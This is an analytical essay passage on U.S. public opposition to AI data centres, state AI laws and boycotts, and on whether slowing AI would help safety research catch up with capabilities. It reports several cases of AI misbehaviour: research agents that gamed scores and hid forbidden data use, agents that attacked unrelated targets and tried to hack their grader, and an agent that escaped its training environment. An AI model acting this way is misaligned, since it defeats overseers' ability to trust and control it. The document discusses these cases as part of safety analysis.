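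Opposition also extends beyond people protecting their own neighbourhoods. Fortune (2026) reports that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, but only 8% know for certain that there is one near their home. The Inquirer (2026) reports that in August, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania did not want the United States to build AI data centres at all.

Money changes some people's minds about data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that support for a data centre in Politico's early poll fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to people's energy bills. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoria softens if companies promise to pay the electricity costs. Japan won consent for reactors in a similar way, by paying the towns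 around them. If companies can buy consent, the backlash will do more to raise the cost of data centres than to reduce their number.

### How much people care

In a Gallup poll, 48% of Americans strongly opposed a local data centre and only 7% strongly favoured one. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) reports that opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July 2026.

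For a while, organised opposition grew even faster than opposition in the polls. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, tracks groups that campaign against data centres. It counted 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). Its count for the second quarter was 843, which suggests that the number of groups had stopped growing rapidly by the summer, though existing groups may have kept gaining members.

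### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

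These numbers are a poor measure of lost computing power, partly because they combine projects that opponents stopped with projects that they only delayed. An earlier Data Center Watch summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two, and only $18 billion of the $64 billion, or 28%, was blocked. If that share still held in early 2026, opponents stopped about $37 billion of projects in the first quarter and delayed the rest.

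The dollar values come from developers' announcements, and some developers announce huge projects before they have a customer or a power supply. It is also hard to tell why a project failed. In Wake County, North Carolina, for example, a developer withdrew its application for a 250-megawatt data centre after protests and petitions. The developer blamed changes to the zoning rules, which the protests may or may not have caused.

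Data Center Watch's count also doesn't subtract projects that moved elsewhere. Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, says in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) that developers who meet a local ban simply go elsewhere. Park has an interest in making bans look futile, but the claim is plausible, since a data centre can often serve customers from hundreds of miles away. If a $5 billion project moved from one county to the next, Data Center Watch would record a $5 billion loss even though the project had only been delayed.

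The count also misses some effects of opposition. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that local and state governments have begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. A developer who avoids such a place never submits an application there that opponents could block.

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, uses a stricter measure, counting only cancellations. It found 16 that resulted from community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at $64 billion. But *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Carbon Direct, 2026) had counted more than 20 cancellations in the first few months of the year, and both trackers suggest that the peak so far came in early 2026.

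### Setting the losses against the boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on the company figures listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

These sums are not directly comparable with the value of blocked projects, because a company spends the price of a data centre over several years. If the average project takes five years, the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 would come to about $40 billion a year, or 5% of what the four companies plan to spend. If opponents actually stopped only 28% of it, the loss would be 1.5% of planned spending. Each further quarter of cancellations would add to that, and the four companies' plans also include chips and data centres in other countries.

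Power shortages probably delay more data centres than protesters do. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of data centres due to open in 2026 to slip to at least 2027, compared with 26% in 2025. Sightline blamed limited power, scarce grid equipment and community opposition, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's estimate is far too high because it takes announcements at face value. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts to the industry and checks them against satellite images and official filings. In the six months to June 2026, the firm's forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by year-end changed by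 only about 1%, and its forecast for data centres that companies rent changed by less than 5%. They say most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and would not have opened in 2026 anyway.

This is good evidence that opposition barely affected construction in 2026, but much weaker evidence about its effect in later years. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion. Protesters who stop a project at the planning stage in 2026 may therefore reduce capacity in 2029 or 2030.

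Opposition can also delay a large, well-funded project. Oracle planned to use a campus in New Mexico that would generate its own electricity from gas. The state received about 7,155 comments on the plans, ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision on the permits. Another state office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, whereas Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in early 2027. Permit decisions partly caused this power shortage, so an estimate that treated power and opposition as separate causes of delay would be misleading.

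Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that new construction is still growing rapidly despite the cancellations and moratoria.

### Moratoria

Gioino reported in May 2026 that 69 local governments had imposed moratoria on data centres. Shah cites a separate count of more than 300 bans and moratoria in cities, towns and counties by July. Different people compiled the two counts, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

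Statewide attempts have had mixed results. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it, and a proposal in Oklahoma failed. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to the largest new data centre projects, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, according to Annenberg.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoria because most covered places where developers were building little. Maine, for instance, had less than five megawatts planned. But they wrote in June, before New York and Texas acted. Texas is one of the places where developers most want to build, so a long pause there would matter far more than all the county bans in rural Indiana.

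### Laws on AI companies

State laws on the AI companies themselves have restricted their work less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar plans from January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

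These laws mainly require companies to disclose and check what they do. A company can assign a few more staff to write reports and keep training models at the same speed.

Public opinion alone probably did not produce these laws. Annenberg found majorities for more regulation among Democrats, Republicans and independents, yet only a few states have such laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after large AI companies lobbied against it. The laws also address the fear of losing control of AI but do nothing for workers who might lose their jobs, a concern that people in the AP-NORC poll considered about equally important.

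### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Before the vote, Politico described data centres as a major risk for politicians who supported them. In its poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, and 36% said the same about a Republican. In closely fought races, candidates and their allies had aired 579 advertisements that mentioned data centres. Nearly all were negative, and almost 80% came from Democrats.

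Analysts disagreed afterwards about how much this mattered. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described AI as newly prominent and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It added that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

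Transformer's view is more convincing on the votes themselves. Many people who say a Democrat could win their vote by opposing a data centre were going to vote for the Democrat anyway. Two weeks before the election, 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centres. Democrats also won widely, including in places without a data centre dispute. A better test would compare districts that had a disputed project with similar districts that didn't, before and after the dispute began. No such study seems to exist yet.

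Politicians may respond even if AI moved few votes, because they can't be sure how many it moved. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a pause on construction in August, and President Trump suggested that developers pay a "dividend" to local communities. But Congress had done little. The House passed legislation asking states to consider measures against higher electricity bills, and it failed in the Senate. Any strong law from the new Congress would probably need Trump's signature, and he has argued that slowing AI would help China.

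### Customers keep coming

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who use it every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans were using chatbots daily by early 2026, and that more people expected AI to affect them badly than well.

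Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. Shoppers who gave up aerosol cans in the 1970s could switch to roll-on deodorant, but AI has no equally useful substitute for many tasks, and some people have to use it at work. One person's refusal would also not prevent the harms that worry people most, such as job losses, because employers could still use AI.

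People can easily switch from one AI company to another. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Some users moved to Anthropic's Claude, so their protest sent money from one leading AI developer to another. The boycott doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting damage. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI might have earned more without the boycott, but any loss was small compared with its growth.

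Employees have more leverage than customers because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest changed who did the work for some years, but little evidence suggests that it held back military AI.

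### Has any research slowed?

No measurement so far shows that public pressure has slowed AI research, and by some measures research sped up while the backlash was growing. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict unseen text, a basic test of progress in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, calculates that the models' errors on this test have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. These figures come from one company, but Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of models from different companies, also reached a record in November 2026, above its earlier trend.

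Research might have advanced even faster without the protests. Nobody has estimated whether it would have, and doing so would be hard because every leading American company faces the same national public opinion. One could compare companies that had planned to build in places where the public turned hostile with companies that had planned to build elsewhere.

Even a serious shortage of data centres might affect customers before researchers. Suppose a company expects to have ten units of computing power, three for research and seven for customers. If opponents block one unit, the company can keep all three for research and cut the customers' share by about 14%. It can't do this indefinitely, because customers pay for much of the research, and new models may need more computing power than the company has.

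Any slowdown would also have several possible causes. Ortutay and Sanders report that some leaders of AI companies have called for slower development so that regulation can catch up. If those companies delay a model in 2027, they may be responding to public opinion, a new law, an electricity shortage or the results of their own tests of the model.

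## Whether public pressure would change the pace of AI safety relative to AI capabilities

If public pressure slows AI capabilities research, safety research may slow too. Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models, and they run their experiments on the same computers as the capabilities researchers. Safety research could still gain on capabilities research, depending on which work the pressure stops, where the blocked work goes and whether anyone puts new money into safety.

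### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose public pressure cuts capabilities research by a fraction x, but a share l of the blocked work moves to another company or country. The world then loses a fraction

e = x(1 − l)

of its capabilities research. Safety research shrinks by f times that fraction, and new safety money adds g, so

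relative pace = (1 + g − f·e) ÷ (1 − e)

If f is 0, safety research doesn't suffer at all. If f is 1, it shrinks by the same percentage as capabilities research.

| Situation | x | l | f | g | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research shrinks half as much as capabilities research | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Half of the blocked work also moves elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.06 |
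| Safety research shrinks one and a half times as much | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| New money then adds 10% to safety research | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Nothing slows down, but safety gets new money | 0 | 0 | – | 0.125 | 1.125 |

Suppose that without any pressure, AI would reach a dangerous level of ability in four years. A 20% cut in capabilities research would extend this to five years. If f is 0.5, safety researchers would work at 90% of their former speed and do four and a half years' worth of research in that time, 12.5% more than without the pressure. If f is 1.5, they would work at 70% of their former speed and do only three and a half years' worth, leaving people less prepared than if there had been no delay.

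Without new safety money, safety research gains when f is below 1 and loses when f is above 1. Displacement makes either effect smaller. With new safety money, safety research gains if g is greater than (f − 1)e.

Funding more safety research is also a much cheaper way to improve the ratio. If the world spent $95 on capabilities for every $5 on safety, a 12.5% rise in safety spending would cost about 63 cents. Getting the same ratio by slowing capabilities research would mean blocking $19 of it. This comparison assumes that research grows in proportion to funding, which is optimistic if experienced safety researchers are scarce.

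### How much safety research depends on new models

Slowing AI development, for example by blocking the next generation of models, would probably harm safety research less now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers would have plenty to study during an extra year or two. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in believing that AI companies were right to keep going until now, but his argument is plausible.

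Researchers also want better AI models because they use them as research assistants. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI agents could carry out safety research by themselves. They chose ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to tricks that get around a model's rules. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the score with the others.

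For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it.

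If agents like these keep improving, a halt to new models would deprive safety researchers of better assistants. But the agents in this experiment already exist and cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. A ban on larger models or a moderate shortage of data centres would barely affect this kind of research.

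Better assistants might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and adjust the training. It would be dangerous to give a very capable model the chance to do something catastrophic to see whether it would, so safety researchers have to interpret indirect signs. AI agents are better at tasks with a clear score. If this is right, holding back more capable agents would slow capabilities research more than safety research, and f would be below 1.

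Public pressure would affect some kinds of safety research more than others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experiments from conceptual research, which tries to work out what an aligned system would be and how to recognise one. Current AI is best suited to experiments, so experimental work would lose the most if public pressure stopped the development of better agents. Conceptual research would lose less and might benefit most from the extra time.

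A general shortage of money or computing power could have the opposite effect, because each company would decide what to cut. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team. If companies under pressure find safety research the easiest thing to cut, f could rise above 1. Pressure that stops a company from training a larger model is therefore more likely to help safety research catch up than pressure that only makes the company poorer.

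### Work that serves both purposes

It is often hard to say whether research is about safety or capabilities. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and also makes it easier to sell.

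Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This excluded methods that made models safer only by making them less capable, but still allowed methods that made them better products. Companies have a commercial reason to fund that kind of work even if the public is indifferent, so an increase in it would be poor evidence that public pressure had worked.

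Safety research may also speed up the technology it is meant to protect people from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. Similarly, biologists in the 1970s needed weakened bacteria before they could begin some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. If new money increased safety research by 10% but also sped up capabilities research by 4%, safety research would gain about 6% relative to capabilities (1.10 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.06).

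Relative pace also measures the amount of safety research, which may not match how much safer AI becomes. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, warn that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with mistakes that human reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will pass it once in 100,000 times. If they share a flaw, they could all pass it as often as once in ten, so a company that treated them as independent would be far too confident in the result.

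There is already some evidence of the underlying problem. Monitors caught Chen and colleagues' agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, or by hiding that they had used forbidden data. Nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

### How much safety money the public could bring

AI safety research is so small that a modest sum could increase it a lot. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. That figure is old and leaves out companies' unpublished work. The largest companies disclose little about how much they spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, reducing and explaining AI's risks, a phrase that could mean 10% or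 40%.

If safety did receive 2% of all AI research money, moving another 1% of the total from capabilities to safety would increase safety research by half and cut capabilities research by only about 1%. The relative pace would then be 1.5 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.5, times what it was before. No plausible cut in capabilities research alone would raise it that much.

The public wants more regulation of AI, but few people have asked for more money for alignment research, and the history of other technologies suggests they won't do so on their own. Nuclear utilities paid for inspectors and simulators after Three Mile Island because an accident at one plant threatened the income of all the others. AI companies have had at least one comparable scare. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the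 system grading them, though nobody was hurt.

Amodei says he wants to slow down because of this incident and the faster pace of AI progress. Anthropic then agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. This is new safety work, but opinion polls do not seem to have prompted it.

### What parents and users obtained

Direct public pressure on AI companies has mostly been about chatbots' effects on their users. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his long conversations with ChatGPT. At the end of September OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about signs of serious distress. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had faced similar lawsuits, and in November it stopped users under 18 from having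 open-ended conversations with the chatbots.

These measures may protect children, but they don't help anyone find out whether a model is hiding something from its developers. The lawsuits did involve one fault that alignment researchers study, since Raine's parents alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his harmful thoughts, an extreme form of sycophancy. But deception during a safety test has no victim who could sue. A company can also show a court that it has installed parental controls, as CT scanner makers could point to a lower radiation dose, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned.

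Users can also press a company to bring back a model with known faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April because it flattered users too much, and Raine had been using GPT-4o. But many users had become attached to the model's warm manner, and some thought of it as a friend. They protested online, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying subscribers could have it back.

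Within a month, customers got OpenAI to restore the model, and a bereaved family sued the company over it. The customers got their way much faster because OpenAI could satisfy them at once and risked losing their subscriptions. They were probably a small minority of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the customers' protest delayed its removal by about six months.

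### When research continues behind closed doors

If public anger makes a company postpone a release, its staff can still use the unreleased model to write code and design its successor. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an internal model is ahead of the latest one OpenAI sells, based on the company's own data. A ban on releases could therefore reduce a company's income, and perhaps its safety budget, while its capabilities research continued largely as before. Outsiders would also have less chance to find the model's faults.

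Customers and talented staff can also move to a competitor. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. In response, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September. OpenAI says the pause did real harm to its competitive position. If so, its rivals gained part of what it lost.

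The simple model may be too optimistic about displacement, because it assumes that when capabilities research moves, the safety research attached to it moves too. Suppose pressure blocks 20% of capabilities research at careful companies, and half of that work moves to companies that do no safety research. If f is 0.5, safety research loses 10%, because the loss applies to all the blocked work, including the half that moved. Capabilities research also loses 10% overall, so the relative pace is 1, compared with 1.06 in the simple model. With a higher f or more displacement, careful companies would be worse off and safety research would fall behind.

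### Whether AI research would move abroad

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts thinks people exaggerate how easily research moves to other countries. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where it depends on skilled people, investors and reliable law. If regulation destroys such a centre, the work usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. For example, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Countries that build nuclear plants today still use types of reactor developed before 1970.

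This fits the evidence from GM crops, since most of Europe's lost field trials do not seem to have moved to the United States. But China now leads the world in building reactors, so an industry can move eventually, even if its designs are old. AI Impacts also accepts that AI researchers can work remotely and that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. However, AI depends on advanced chips, and at several stages of their production only one or a few companies can do the work. Governments could therefore control the hardware without watching every researcher. Heninger points out that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, so a determined government can cheat.

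Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead anyway, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

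If the American lead is short, the benefit of a pause runs out once Chinese companies catch up. If the United States had an eight-month lead and paused for a year, someone else would reach the same level after about eight months. A short lead doesn't mean that l in the model is high on the day the pause begins, because Chinese companies would not automatically do the blocked American work.

### The case for slowing AI

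Katja Grace, whose work on Asilomar appears above, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared an AI catastrophe had been too quick to dismiss slowing AI down. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies and that people can help slow AI without worldwide agreement. A researcher can change jobs, a company can delay a model and a government can require tests. Grace also questioned whether countries are in a race they would want to win, because if winning quickly brings a serious chance of losing control of AI, the winner faces that danger along with everyone else.

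If racing raised the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 30%, a country would need to gain a great deal from winning to justify the extra 20 percentage points, and if both sides believed this, both would want to slow down. But if even one government or company puts the extra risk at 1%, it has a reason to keep racing, and its rivals then have a reason to fear what happens if it wins. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues on similar grounds that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

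The protests against GM crops are encouraging for people who want to slow AI. Campaigners faced rich companies and had no proven disaster to point to, and many of their best-known protests were small, but the EU stopped approving new GM crops for years. They did have important advantages: several governments included Green parties, a few ministers and supermarket chains could keep most GM food off the market, and shoppers lost almost nothing by going without it. AI campaigners would have to persuade people to give up better versions of something they already find useful. AI companies have also so far cared more about growth than short-term profit, which makes a boycott less of a threat.

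A determined American government could still slow AI much more than any European government could slow GM crops, because several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The GM campaign suggests that protest works best when a few powerful institutions can act on it without losing much. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by persuading one important regulator than by winning over another 10% of the public.

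### The case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on the newest models. A pause would take away that feedback, so their theories could go wrong without anyone noticing. In effect, Belrose claims that f is high. The reply is that researchers have not come close to understanding the models they already have. This reply is much stronger in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, but a long enough pause could make the old models a poor guide to new ones.

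Belrose also fears that enforcing a long pause could lead to permanent tyranny. As training methods improve, someone might eventually be able to build a dangerous AI on an ordinary computer, and only a very powerful world government could stop everybody. AI Impacts replies that ordinary national rules have held back other technologies for decades without a police state. It also expects training methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would go elsewhere. Most of its examples lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a permanent ban. They suggest that people could halt AI for a generation without giving up democracy, provided the most capable systems still needed large numbers of chips.

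A pause could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for four years while the computing power that companies can afford doubles every year. When the law expires, a company could make its next run 16 times larger. Without the freeze, safety researchers could have studied the models in between and found problems while the problems were still small.

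Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and some researchers would leave the field, so the jump would be smaller than this calculation implies. But people are unlikely to sell their chips or change careers because of a pause they expect to end within a year. The worry therefore applies most to a pause of a year or two that ends with a sudden return to full speed, which is also the kind a government could most easily agree to. Raising the permitted size in steps would avoid much of the problem.

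### Speeding up defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather speed up protective technologies than give anyone the power to stop progress. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed putting more effort into defenses such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack. This is a form of differential technological development that doesn't involve slowing anything down. A city can install air filters without agreement from China or OpenAI, and the filters are useful even if nobody ever builds a dangerous AI.

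It also avoids most of the difficulties in the model, because it blocks no capabilities research that could move elsewhere. But air filters and vaccines mainly protect people from someone who uses AI to create a disease. They would do less against an AI system that its developers had lost control of. Defences also take time to install. If AI can find weaknesses in software within hours and hospitals need months to repair them, faster AI development could still favour attackers.

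Buterin has since accepted that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

### Limits that rise as safety improves

Some AI companies have proposed tying the pace of capabilities research to progress on safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

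A limit of this kind could change the relative pace more than an ordinary pause would. A company that wanted to build a more capable AI system would first have to solve a safety problem, so it would have a commercial reason to move its best staff to safety research. In the model, f would fall as g rose. The limit would also avoid a sudden jump if the steps were small.

Everything then depends on what the companies measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and a lower number is better. In general,

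perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's abilities come from this skill, and published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

Jared Kaplan, who holds the same post at Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the limit could shift work to that method and keep making its models more capable.

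OpenAI's history suggests this problem is serious. As thezvi points out, its figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training, so a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of it. Perplexity has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now, at least until companies adjusted to it. Companies also divide text into pieces in different ways, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare.

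The proposal also doesn't specify who would check that companies obeyed, what would happen if one didn't, or where the first limit would be set. Until these details are settled, a company that kept to the limit could fall behind one that only claimed to. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

Companies have done much less so far. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research on improving future models. This waiting period at least addresses internal use of unreleased models, which a ban on releases would miss.

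Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and the six-week delay is a better sign that it will give up some speed for safety. A six-week delay every year would cut the time available for training by about 12%. The company says it is using the delay for safety work, so f would be low, but other companies could catch up in the meantime.

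There is little evidence that public opinion caused either decision. Public opinion could matter more if these ideas become law. Amodei has proposed legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Congress would have to pass it. A voter who wants AI to slow down might support such a bill without knowing whether its limits cover reinforcement learning, while the companies' lobbyists would know exactly which wording to ask for.
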